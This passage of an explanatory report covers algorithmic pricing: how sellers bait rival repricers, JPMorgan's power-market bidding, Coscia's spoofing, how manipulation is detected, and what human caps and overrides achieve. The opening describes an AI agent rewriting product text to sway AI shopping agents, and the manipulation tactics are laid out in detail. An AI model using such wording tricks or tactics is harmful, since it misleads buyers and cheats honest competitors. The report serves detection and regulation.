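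Allouah and colleagues gave an AI agent competitors' sales data and asked it to improve a product's description for AI shoppers. Its edits could substantially increase market share, even though the product itself stayed the same.

The scoring formula from the simulation shows why this could also weaken price competition. If two products are equally good and a new description raises one product's score by 0.50, its share of purchases rises from 50% to 62%. The seller would have to cut its price by about 1.67 per unit to get the same result. Rewriting the text costs almost nothing, so the seller has less reason to cut its price.

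A seller can edit a product description without manipulating the model. A clearer description may help the model recognise that the product suits the customer, which benefits the customer too. A marketplace can test whether wording alone affects the model's choices by showing it two accurate descriptions of the same product that contain the same facts. If the model chooses one far more often, the wording is affecting its choices and taking sales from competitors whose products are no worse.

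## What people who know the market can recognise

In most of the tactics described in earlier sections, each price or review looks ordinary by itself, and a person has to know how the market normally works to see what the pattern means. For example, a price of $20 at two in the morning breaks no rule that software could check. It looks suspicious only to someone who knows that the nearest rival's repricer updates at six and that hardly anyone shops in between. That person also needs the right records and has to rule out innocent explanations.

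### Six tactics and their traces

Fake orders come from financial markets, and bids for side payments come from electricity markets. A case of each follows the table. A seller using below-cost bait briefly sets its price below its own cost so that rivals' repricing software cuts their prices too. Once the rivals have sold out at a loss, the seller can raise its price.

| Tactic | Trace it leaves | Data needed | Knowledge that makes it suspicious | Innocent explanation |
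|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting | A sudden rise that rivals follow, then small cuts until the next rise | Time-stamped prices from every seller of the product | Which rivals use repricers, and what rules they follow | Low stock, a dearer supplier or the end of a sale |
| Overnight price baiting | A high price in the quietest hours, which drops soon after a rival's update | Prices by the minute and sales by the hour | When the rival's software updates | A daily promotion that ends at midnight |
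| Below-cost bait | A very low offer that disappears once rivals have cut their prices | Prices, stock levels and the buyers of rivals' stock | What the product costs wholesale | Clearance of old stock, or a typing error |
| Fake orders in a trading book | Large orders that vanish when a small order on the other side trades | Every order and cancellation, with the trader's identity and times in milliseconds | How often and how fast ordinary traders cancel | A trader withdrawing outdated prices after news |
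| Bought reviews | A burst of five-star reviews, then falling ratings | Review dates, reviewers' accounts, refunds and recruitment posts | How many reviews such sales usually produce | A product launch or a mention in the press |
| Bids designed to collect side payments | A plant that loses money at market prices but earns a lot in compensation | Bids, running costs and each type of payment | How the compensation formula works | A plant that the grid needs for reliability |

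People who know a market often lack the data they need. Any competitor can record prices, but only the exchange can see which trader placed which order. Sherry He and colleagues had to join private groups to learn which sellers were buying reviews.

A baited seller may also have little reason to complain. In *How Pricing Automation is Impacting E-Commerce*, Popescu attributes prices that cycle around a certain level to a strategic seller gaming its competitors' repricers. She advises sellers who suspect this not to make rash decisions, since their own prices will probably stay profitable. A reader who worked in the repricing industry commented that he had been recommending off-peak price increases to his users.

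A seller that wants to know what causes a rival's price drop can easily test this by moving its own daily update from 6 a.m. to 4 a.m. If the drop moves too, a promotion that ends at midnight can't be the explanation.

Below-cost bait is harder to identify, because software faults can look the same. Popescu describes an incident in December 2014 in which a fault in a repricing tool cut prices on Amazon to as little as one cent, and some sellers lost their whole stock within an hour. To identify deliberate bait, an investigator would have to check whether the seller that started the price fall had also bought its rivals' stock or raised its price once they sold out.

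### Power plants that profited by losing money

Grid operators use software to choose which power plants run, based on the plants' bids. They also make side payments to plants whose market revenue doesn't cover what they bid, so that owners don't lose money by following the operator's instructions. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission investigated how an energy subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan collected these payments in California and the Midwest, and its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) sets out twelve bidding strategies. JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million and admitted the facts, but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

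The first strategy began on September 8, 2010, at two old gas-fired units in Huntington Beach. Each had a minimum stable output of 91 megawatts and a maximum of about 225. California's rules let owners price the minimum output at up to twice its estimated cost, so JPMorgan asked for about $90 per megawatt-hour when the market price was $30 to $35. For everything above the minimum, it bid −$30, the lowest price allowed, which meant it was offering to pay the grid operator to take the electricity.

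At full output, the average price of the whole bid was

(91 × $90 − 134 × $30) / 225, or about $19.

The units therefore looked cheap, and the software often selected them for the next day. On that day, JPMorgan bid to buy back the electricity above the minimum for slightly more than the expected market price. The software often accepted and turned the units down to 91 megawatts. In that situation, the −$30 bids had little effect on the compensation formula. JPMorgan received its full $90 price for the minimum output and also kept market revenue for the same electricity.

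On September 22, one unit earned $71,962 in the market and cost $106,567 to run. A side payment of $159,987 turned this loss into a profit of $125,382. Over about six months, the two units took in $21.9 million from the market and $34.6 million in side payments, against running costs of $29.5 million.

Every bid in this strategy was within the permitted range, so checking each price would not have flagged any of them. A person looking at the totals could have seen that units that had rarely run before September were now getting most of their income from compensation.

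The California grid operator's market monitors, whose job is to watch for abuse, questioned JPMorgan's traders by phone in March and April 2011. The traders said they wanted the software to pick their units. The monitors asked why they had bid −$30 instead of agreeing to accept any market price, which the software ranked above any bid that named a price. The traders answered that accepting any price could pay them too little. They did not mention that doing so would also have disqualified the units from the side payments. The monitors could ask about the −$30 bids because they knew how the software ranked bids and how the compensation rules worked.

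On March 25, 2011, 198 days after JPMorgan's strategy began, the grid operator filed a rule change to block it. The flaw had been in the formula since April 2009, before the strategy began, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013), and the operator expected to recover about $52 million in overpayments from several sellers.

Closing that loophole did not end the problem. JPMorgan started ten of the twelve strategies while the investigation was under way. In one, it bid −$30 for the last hours of a day, then asked for $999 per megawatt-hour from midnight to 2 a.m. The software evaluated one day at a time and allowed for the time the plants needed to shut down, so JPMorgan received $999 per megawatt-hour for electricity worth about $12.

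A member of the Midwest operator's staff stopped another attempt by intervening manually before it cost anything. In October 2010, JPMorgan changed the minimum running time of a Michigan plant from 4 hours to 20 after learning that the plant would run late the next evening. The operator's software would have treated the 20 hours as a physical limit, and JPMorgan would have received about $2.5 million for a run that used $123,000 of gas. JPMorgan's compliance staff had written that 20 hours did not fit the equipment's design.

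FERC ordered that $124 million of the settlement go to California's electricity customers. It also found that the −$30 bids had displaced other power plants, so honest competitors lost sales too.

### Orders that were meant to disappear

Michael Coscia, a commodities trader with 25 years' experience, exploited other traders' algorithms in much less time. An exchange's order book lists the prices and quantities at which traders are offering to buy or sell. Many trading algorithms treat a large quantity on one side as a sign of where the price will go. FCA's *Final Notice* (2013), issued by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reconstructs one sequence in oil futures:

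1. Coscia's program placed an order to buy 17 contracts at $115.86, when the lowest selling offer was $115.88.
2. Over the next quarter of a second, it placed three orders to sell a total of 261 contracts at successively lower prices.
3. Other sellers reacted to the apparent extra supply and sold him 17 contracts at $115.86.
4. The program cancelled all three large orders, then repeated the trick in reverse and sold the 17 contracts at $115.88.

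Coscia made $340 in under a second, and often repeated the pattern hundreds of times a day. According to the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy", which the programmer took to mean provoking other algorithms. In CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2013), a panel likewise found that the system misled other algorithmic traders. One firm testified that it lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, and another estimated its losses in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

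Coscia's defence pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. Many cancellations are legitimate. A "fill-or-kill" order, for example, cancels itself unless it can trade in full at once. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* quotes the court's distinction between lawful orders, which traders cancel because of something that happens after they place them, and fake orders, which they never mean to trade. Coscia's program withdrew the large orders as soon as one of them began to fill, but let partly filled small orders stand.

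A high cancellation rate was therefore weak evidence, but several comparisons set him apart. The comparisons in the table come from the FCA and the Seventh Circuit, except for how long orders lasted, which comes from Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld*.

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average order size shown in Brent crude futures | 40 contracts | 2 contracts across the market |
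| Large orders that traded on the exchange ICE | 0.5% | About 52% of his own small orders |
| Large orders that lasted more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average size shown, divided by average size filled | About 16 | 0.91 to 2.64 for other traders |

John Redman, a director of compliance at ICE's parent company, told the jury that traders normally use orders of roughly one size, with one cancellation rate. Coscia used two sizes and cancelled almost all of the large orders. A program can calculate the cancellation rate for each size, but it took someone who knew ordinary trading to recognise that there should have been only one rate.

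ICE investigated and identified the pattern with a monitoring tool, and Coscia stopped when he learned of the exchange's concerns. The FCA dates his trading on ICE from September 6 to October 18, 2011, about six weeks. CME's panel dates the start of his trading on its exchanges to August 15, about nine weeks before he stopped. At least one large trading firm had already left ICE because of the pattern's effect on its algorithms.

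Proving what he intended took far longer. In July 2013 the FCA fined him $903,176, and the US futures regulator announced a $2.8 million settlement and a one-year trading ban (CFTC, 2013). A jury convicted him after a trial that began in October 2015, and the appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017. Schulte Roth & Zabel caution that statistics alone might not have been enough, because the court also relied on other evidence, such as the programmer's testimony.

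### What human raters can change

Search companies also employ people to judge results, but divide the work between raters and spam reviewers. Google's raters are outside contractors who score pages and compare lists of results, using guidelines that the company publishes. Their scores help engineers decide whether to adopt a proposed change to the ranking algorithm, but do not directly affect the ranking of the pages they score.

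If a reviewer at Google finds that a site breaks the company's spam policies, Google can lower the site's position in search results or remove it entirely. Google calls this a manual action. It notifies the site's owner, who can fix the problem and ask for another review.

A rater who sees only the query and the page can recognise an unhelpful page that has copied the wording of top-ranked pages, but can't tell whether its links come from sites with the same owner or whether software produced its clicks. A spam reviewer with access to ownership and click records can. Neither would easily notice the missing page about the animal in the earlier "jaguar" example, because both judge existing pages. Someone who knows the subject would have to look for what users can no longer find.

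### Auditing an algorithm by its regret

Checking a pricing algorithm is difficult because a high price may have many causes. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2026) summarises an audit that Hartline and co-authors developed in 2024 and 2025. The audit applies a statistical test to data that the algorithm collects while in use, so the auditor does not need the algorithm's code or any messages between sellers.

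The auditor uses the prices the seller charged, how much it sold, and how likely the algorithm was to have charged other prices at the time to estimate what those other prices would have earned. An algorithm passes if its swap regret, the gain it missed by not consistently replacing one price with another, is close to zero.

In the two-seller example, a seller that charges the Nash price of 1.56 has no regret and passes. If both sellers charge the joint-monopoly price of 2.08, each could earn 0.17 more per period, almost 7% of its profit, by cutting its price to 1.67. Both therefore fail, whether they colluded or were oblivious sellers with bad estimates.

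Passing shows that a seller responded well to the prices its rivals charged. It does not show that those prices were low or that the seller had no part in raising them. At least three kinds of harm can get through:

- **Leadership.** A seller that charges 1.63 to lead a best-responding rival gives up only 0.004 per period, less than 0.2% of its profit. An audit with a 1% tolerance would pass both sellers, although their buyers lose 0.125.
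- **Overnight resetting.** Take the earlier case in which a seller raises its price from $12 to $20 at 2 a.m. and its rival follows at six. Suppose that the product costs $10 and that one of the day's 100 customers buys during the night. The seller gives up about $2 by losing that sale. If it then sells to the other 99 at $19.98, its regret is about 0.2% of its profit. The audit takes the rival's higher daytime price as given, even though the seller caused it.
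- **Overstated costs.** Two sellers with no costs that charge 2.08 would pass if the auditor believed that each unit cost them 0.83, because 2.08 would then be the Nash price. Someone who knows the industry has to judge which costs are plausible.

An honest algorithm could also fail because it hasn't finished learning. Hartline's worst-case guarantee of low swap regret requires 3.2 million rounds, which would take about 30 years at one update every five minutes. Ordinary markets should be much easier to learn than the worst case, but an auditor would still have to allow for some early mistakes.

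Hartline and colleagues argue that banning the exchange of information between algorithms, as some recent US laws and proposals attempt to do, would be counterproductive. They prove that, in some games, algorithms with no swap regret can't avoid generating information that is valuable to the players. A strict ban on such information could therefore exclude the algorithms that the audit is meant to approve. The games in the proof need not resemble a retail market, though, and they note that learning algorithms provably reach the Nash outcome in certain pricing games, where this conflict need not arise.

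### Two million notifications a day

None of these methods helps if there are too many cases for people to review. Musolff's findings draw on the repricing company's data, which contain 1.33 billion notifications over 577 days, or about 2.3 million a day. A filter that flagged only one in 10,000 would produce about 230 cases a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would occupy five people full-time.

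Most of those cases would probably be innocent. If 20 notifications a day came from real manipulation and the filter caught all of them, the other 210 daily flags would be false alarms. Investment firms sent the UK regulator 1,018 reports of suspicious transactions in 2012, according to the FCA's *Market Watch 44* (2013), and the filter would produce that many cases in less than five days. Only 100 of the firms' reports concerned manipulation or similar abuse.

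Software can reduce the reviewers' workload by grouping related alerts before anyone sees them. If a seller baits its rivals on 200 products every night for a month, that could produce 6,000 alerts that require only one decision. Repetition is also useful evidence, because thirty identical price rises have fewer possible causes than a single one. Rare events need a separate filter based on the money at stake, because a system that waits for a pattern to repeat would miss something like the $2.5 million Michigan bid.

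Software should therefore track how often a price rises at night, how much of a plant's income comes from compensation, and whether a trader cancels large orders more often than small ones. People who know the market should decide what counts as normal, question the seller and judge whether the answers make sense. They should also choose what the software looks for next, since a filter built for JPMorgan's first strategy would not have detected its later ones.

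### The EU's rules for trading firms

European Union law requires a similar division of work at investment firms that trade by algorithm. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, covers staff knowledge, live alerts and ways to stop an algorithm.

Firms must employ enough people who understand their trading systems, the strategies those systems carry out, how to monitor and test them, and the firm's legal obligations. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work and must stay in continuous contact with colleagues who have detailed technical knowledge.

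During trading hours, both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk-control function must monitor it. The system must generate alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. Coscia's cycle took about two-thirds of a second, so he could have completed seven cycles before anyone saw an alert. People alerted after five seconds can still stop a faulty algorithm, but only after it has made its first bad trades.

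Firms also need a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their outstanding orders. Compliance staff must have access to it or be able to contact someone who does. A separate surveillance system checks for signs of market manipulation and generally has to produce alerts by the start of the next trading day. Firms must review at least once a year whether that system raises too many false alarms or misses real cases.

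A firm can't be relied on to report manipulation it planned. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring firms that give clients direct access to an exchange to monitor those clients' orders and be able to block them. Coscia accessed ICE through such a firm.

An online shop could copy much of this at a modest cost. It would need an alert for unusual price changes and someone who knows which rivals follow its prices. An alert for any price that doubled within a week would have caught the runaway biology book in about three days. A trading firm can stop by cancelling its orders and waiting, but a shop that switches off its repricer still has to display some price or stop selling, so its staff should choose a fallback price in advance.

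## How well human caps and overrides work

Staff can set fallback prices and price limits before anything goes wrong. A guardrail is a cap or floor that people set, and it replaces any algorithmic output above the cap or below the floor. An override happens when a person replaces one particular algorithmic decision. Research on guardrails is mostly theoretical, and the evidence on overrides comes mainly from a fashion retailer, nine hotels and a laboratory.

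### When a cap adds nothing

*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) models a guardrail in which the firm charges the algorithm's price or a human cap, whichever is lower. In the paper's example, software recommends $5.10 a gallon for petrol. The station manager knows that the station around the corner charges $4.80, so he or she sets a cap of $5.00, and drivers pay $5.00.

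A cap changes the price only when the algorithm's price is above it. A cap above the best price can only help, because any price it lowers moves closer to the best one. A cap below the best price sometimes replaces a good price with a worse one.

In the two-seller example used throughout, a seller's forgone profit is the square of the distance between its price and its best response. A price off by 0.10 costs the seller 0.01 per period, and one off by 0.50 costs 0.25. A binding cap therefore reduces the forgone profit if it is closer to the best response than the algorithm's price is.

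Suppose the best price is 1.56 and an analyst caps the price at 1.46. The algorithm estimates the best price by averaging independent readings, each typically off by 0.50. With few readings, its estimate is often far too high, and the cap prevents some of the resulting losses. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the cap raises average profit with up to 17 readings and lowers it with 18 or more. With a very large number of readings, the estimate is about 1.56 every time, and the cap reduces the seller's profit by 0.01 per period.

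Chen and colleagues conclude that a cap usually does not help an algorithm whose error keeps shrinking, unless the cap also becomes more accurate. An analyst could set a very high cap to be safe, but it would rarely bind. They cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) in which merchants could change a planning system's recommendations. The changes reduced profit overall but increased it for growing products with little sales history, which is where this model would predict that people help.

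### Matching a rival's price

A seller whose demand estimate leaves out rivals' prices can keep overpricing even as it collects more data, because of omitted-variable bias. Chen and colleagues suggest capping its price at the rival's current price, a limit that a manager can check without knowing anything about demand.

If the rival charges the Nash price of 1.56 and the algorithm proposes 2.08, this cap raises the seller's profit from 2.17 to 2.44, the most it can earn against that rival. Its customers pay a quarter less. The rival's profit falls from 2.77 to 2.44, because it no longer gains customers from the seller's overpricing.

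The same cap works badly if the rival's low price is bait. If the rival charges 0.80, the best response is to charge 1.41, which earns 1.99. Matching the rival's price earns 1.62, which is still more than the 1.53 earned at the uncapped price of 2.08. By Chen and colleagues' formula, matching earns less than having no cap only if the rival charges less than 0.69.

This break-even point rises as the algorithm improves. Suppose both sellers' past prices averaged 1.56 and varied by the same amount, with a correlation of 0.5. The algorithm would then propose 1.76, and matching would lose money whenever the rival charged less than 1.24. If the past prices were uncorrelated, the algorithm would already propose 1.56, and matching any lower price would lose money.

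A price floor can limit the damage from bait. If the seller never prices below 1.30, it earns 1.98 when its rival charges 0.80, almost as much as the best response would earn.

Matching a rival's lower price does nothing if both sellers' prices drift to 2.08 together, because neither price is ever above the other. A fixed cap of 1.70 would force a lower price, and the first seller to adopt it would earn 2.78 if its rival kept charging 2.08. If both adopted it, customers would pay 18% less, but each seller's earnings would fall from 2.60 to 2.52. A seller that expects its rival to follow therefore has little reason to adopt the cap, even though it would help customers.

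Chen and colleagues treat past prices as given, but in practice a cap also changes the data the algorithm learns from. If the seller matches every change in its rival's price, the two prices always move together in its records, and omitted-variable bias keeps the algorithm's proposal at 2.08. The cap prevents the loss but also prevents the algorithm from correcting its mistake. To correct it, the seller would sometimes have to charge a different price from its rival.

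### Wrong demand curves and bad records

An algorithm can also make a lasting error by fitting the wrong kind of demand curve. Suppose a shop with no costs has tested ten prices:

| Price | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 60 | 45 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Revenue | 120 | 180 | 120 | 80 | 50 | 36 | 28 | 16 | 18 | 0 |

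The algorithm fits a straight line to the sales figures, roughly 47 − 2.94 × price, and proposes a price of 8, which earns 80. An analyst can see that, of the tested prices, 4 earned the most. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the analyst limits the algorithm to prices between 2 and 6, the tested prices on either side of 4. The shop then charges 6 and earns 120.

The shop could charge 4, but the best price may lie between two tested prices, which the shop can find only by fitting a curve. The analyst's choice is also based on fewer sales than the algorithm's line, so chance can mislead the analyst more easily. Chen and colleagues prove that the range never reduces profit if it contains the true best price and profit has a single peak.

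The analyst's range may still leave an error in place. In Chen and colleagues' illustration, the best price is 4, but the fitted line implies a price of about 5.05. The analyst's range of 4 to 6 includes that price, so it doesn't change it.

False records can cause similar problems in demand forecasting. If 10% of records overstate demand by 50 units, the algorithm's forecasts will be 5 units too high on average, no matter how many records it has. If true demand never exceeds 100, a cap of 95 or more makes no forecast less accurate, although a cap above 105 has no effect. Statistical tests for bad records might make the cap unnecessary, but Chen and colleagues leave them out.

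Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied a hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where a technical fault had given incorrect data to the system that scored each case's risk. Staff were more likely to override the system when its score was wrong, even though they had no fixed cap to apply.

### How overrides work at Zalando

In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (2024), Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues tested overrides at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer with more than 50 million customers. Three of the four researchers worked there.

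Zalando's software forecasts demand for each product in each country at 15 discount levels. It then chooses discounts between 0% and 70% to maximise profit, subject to a revenue target. Guardrails limit the size of discounts and how much a price can change from week to week.

Category managers, who each specialise in one part of the range, can override the result. They may know about a new trend before it appears in the sales data. But their overrides can only lower a price or leave it unchanged, and the managers choose the same discount for every country. During the period studied, overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

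Pricing managers in each country then approve or reject the overrides in batches, which can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts fits the country's business limits and do not review individual prices. This second check can therefore catch an overspent discount budget but will probably miss a bad price for one pair of boots.

### What happened when Zalando blocked overrides

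The first experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. For each proposed override, the researchers compared the profit margin that Zalando's software predicted at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. They included only the half that looked worst by this comparison. Zalando then blocked these overrides for randomly chosen groups of similar products and allowed them for the rest. The category managers did not know about the experiment.

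The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and lasted 13 days. This time Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. The table's columns for this experiment include only products for which managers had approved an override. All figures in the table show the effect of blocking.

| | First experiment: worse half only | Second experiment: all overrides | Second experiment: worse half | Second experiment: better half |
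|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +36% | +15% | +15% | +15% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% | −27% | −50% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −21% | −51% |
| Profit | +237% | −13% (uncertain) | +11% (uncertain) | −32% |

(The price changes are conversions from logarithms. Huelden and colleagues give the first as 30% and the second as 14%.)

The 237% gain applies only to the products in the experiment, not to Zalando's total profit, and it is measured against the small profit those products would have made with the overrides. Huelden and colleagues split the products into two groups by predicted quality and found that, with the overrides, one group would have made a profit and the other a loss.

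In the second experiment, blocking all overrides had no clear effect on profit because the good and bad overrides partly offset each other. Blocking the better half reduced profit by about a third, which is strong evidence that some managers knew something useful. Across Zalando's whole range, including products that nobody had overridden, units sold fell by about 5%, but the changes in revenue and profit were too small to distinguish from chance.

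The evidence against the worse half of the overrides is less consistent. Blocking them greatly increased profit in the first experiment, but the gain in the second was small and could be due to chance. Huelden and colleagues suggest that the second experiment included too few of the affected products to measure the effect precisely. Two weeks is also a short time in fashion retailing, where a discount that loses money at first may pay off later if it clears stock that would otherwise sell for even less at the end of the season.

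Zalando could use its own forecasts to identify overrides that beat its algorithm's prices. Huelden and colleagues attribute this to guardrails that sometimes stop the algorithm from choosing a large discount, even when its forecast supports one. A manager can exceed those limits. The best overrides may therefore be those where a manager chooses a discount that the forecast supports but a guardrail blocks, though the experiments did not test this directly.

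Zalando could use the same predictions to block only the overrides that seem likely to lose money. This would probably raise its profit, but customers would lose those discounts. Letting the better half of the overrides through benefits both the company and its customers. These results might not apply where managers can also raise prices. At Zillow, where managers allegedly raised the company's offers for houses, the sellers gained and the company lost.

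### Hotel managers who leave prices unchanged

At Zalando, the algorithm's latest price stays in place if a manager does nothing. At the nine hotels studied in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023), the old price stays until a manager accepts a recommendation or enters a new price by hand.

The hotels are family-run, have about 50 rooms each and buy recommendations from the same revenue management company. Garcia and colleagues had about 14 months of data for each hotel. In the part of the data they analysed most closely, the recommendation for a given room and arrival date changed about once a week, but managers updated the price about once every 35 days. The University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* attributes this to the large number of recommendations.

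When managers did change a price, they copied the recommendation exactly 84% of the time, rising to 95% when the recommended change was more than 10%. This is surprising, because a person checking for mistakes would presumably examine large changes more closely. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, while setting a different price requires opening another screen and typing it in. A busy manager may notice that a price is badly out of date but lack the time to work out a better one.

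When managers set prices by hand, they changed them by only about 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation. Garcia and colleagues argue that managers expect the recommended changes to be exaggerated. The company that provides the recommendations has a reason to exaggerate, because a larger change is more likely to get a manager's attention. It may recommend a 12% rise when the best estimate is 10%, in which case a manager who clicks "accept" charges too much.

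Garcia and colleagues estimate from their model that recommendations overstate the necessary change by about a fifth. They had no access to the company's algorithm, so they inferred this figure from how managers respond. If the estimate is right, human approval makes the recommendations less accurate.

They also used the model to estimate what would happen if hotels let the algorithm set prices directly. For every €100 of profit a hotel would miss by never changing its prices, it still misses €97 to €99 under the current arrangement, depending on the hotel. With full delegation to an algorithm that no longer exaggerates, it would miss €64 to €96. About 80% of the improvement comes from changing prices more often.

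Managers could in principle do better than the algorithm, because about two-thirds of the variation in the best price, as estimated for all nine hotels together, depends on information only the manager can obtain. But collecting and using that information takes so much effort that managers rarely do it. The model also implies that delegation would be worse than the current arrangement if managers were well informed and could adjust prices easily.

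No hotel switched to full delegation, so these results depend on the model. They also measure only the hotels' losses, not whether guests would pay more. Garcia and colleagues chose hotels that were not next to another client of the same company, to reduce concerns about collusion. Their estimates therefore can't show what would happen if neighbouring hotels all delegated their prices to the same software.

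### Overriding an algorithm that keeps prices high

An override can also disrupt an algorithm that is good at keeping prices high. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) tested this in a laboratory with 300 participants in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*. They note that most research assumes firms simply adopt pricing algorithms, and that Leisten (2024) is one of the few theoretical exceptions to include oversight by managers.

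Participants played in pairs as sellers with no costs. Each chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper seller as long as the price was no higher than 4. If the prices were equal, the sellers split the customers. Prices of 0, 1 and 2 were Nash prices, and 4 was the joint-monopoly price. Each participant played five games of many rounds, usually against a new opponent each time.

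The researchers trained a Q-learning algorithm against other algorithms before the experiment, and it did not learn during the experiment. It starts by charging 4 and continues to do so as long as both sellers charge 4. If the other seller charges anything else, the algorithm charges 1 in the next round. It returns to 4 only after both sellers have charged 1 in the same round.

Undercutting this algorithm does not pay. Two sellers that both charge 4 each earn 120 per round, or 240 over two rounds. A seller that cuts its price to 3 earns 180 in that round. If it and the algorithm both charge 1 in the next round, it earns 30, for a total of 210.

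One group of participants set all their prices themselves. The "outsourcing" group could hand over pricing to the algorithm at the start of each game, but then had to accept its prices until the game ended. The "recommendation" group could also adopt the algorithm at the start, but could override its price in any round.

Letting participants override the algorithm increased adoption from about 53% of cases to 82%. The table shows the average market price, where the market price is the lower of the two sellers' prices.

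| | No algorithm | Outsourcing | Recommendation with overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 2.52 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| Fifth game | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.22 |

When both sellers outsourced their pricing, the price was always 4. But after the first game, both sellers outsourced in only about a quarter of the outsourcing group's markets. In the recommendation group, both sellers used the algorithm in at least 62% of markets, yet prices were even lower than in the outsourcing group because participants often departed from the algorithm's advice.

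The algorithm's rule helps explain how a single price cut could keep prices low. If one seller undercuts and then tries to restore the high price by charging 4 again, the other seller's algorithm recommends 1 in that round. Because the two prices don't match, it recommends 1 in the next round too. Prices recover only if both sellers follow the advice to charge 1 in the same round. Normann and colleagues found that participants often followed the advice to punish a price cut but did not learn well enough how to return to the high price.

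In the fifth game, customers paid 29% less when sellers could override the algorithm than when sellers had no algorithm. The sellers' combined profit was also 29% lower, because they had no costs and nearly all customers bought. A manager judged on profit would consider these overrides a failure, but a competition authority might welcome them.

Experienced managers might learn to follow such an algorithm more consistently than laboratory participants who play five games. The experiment also provides little evidence about overrides of an algorithm that makes mistakes because it ignores its rivals, since the algorithm it used responded to its rival and had learned how to keep prices high.

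### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
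- remain aware that people tend to trust automated output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14's human oversight requirement does not apply to a typical repricer, Zalando's discounts or a marketplace's search results, because ordinary retail pricing and product ranking are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list does include AI systems that filter or evaluate job applicants and systems that price life and health insurance for individuals, so Article 14 could apply to an insurer's pricing software.

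These duties do not apply yet. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but an amending law entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

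Article 14 does not limit how many decisions one person may oversee, and it does not require that overrides improve the results. The hotel managers whom Garcia and colleagues studied could already reject or replace any recommendation, but they rarely had time to do more than accept it or keep the old price.
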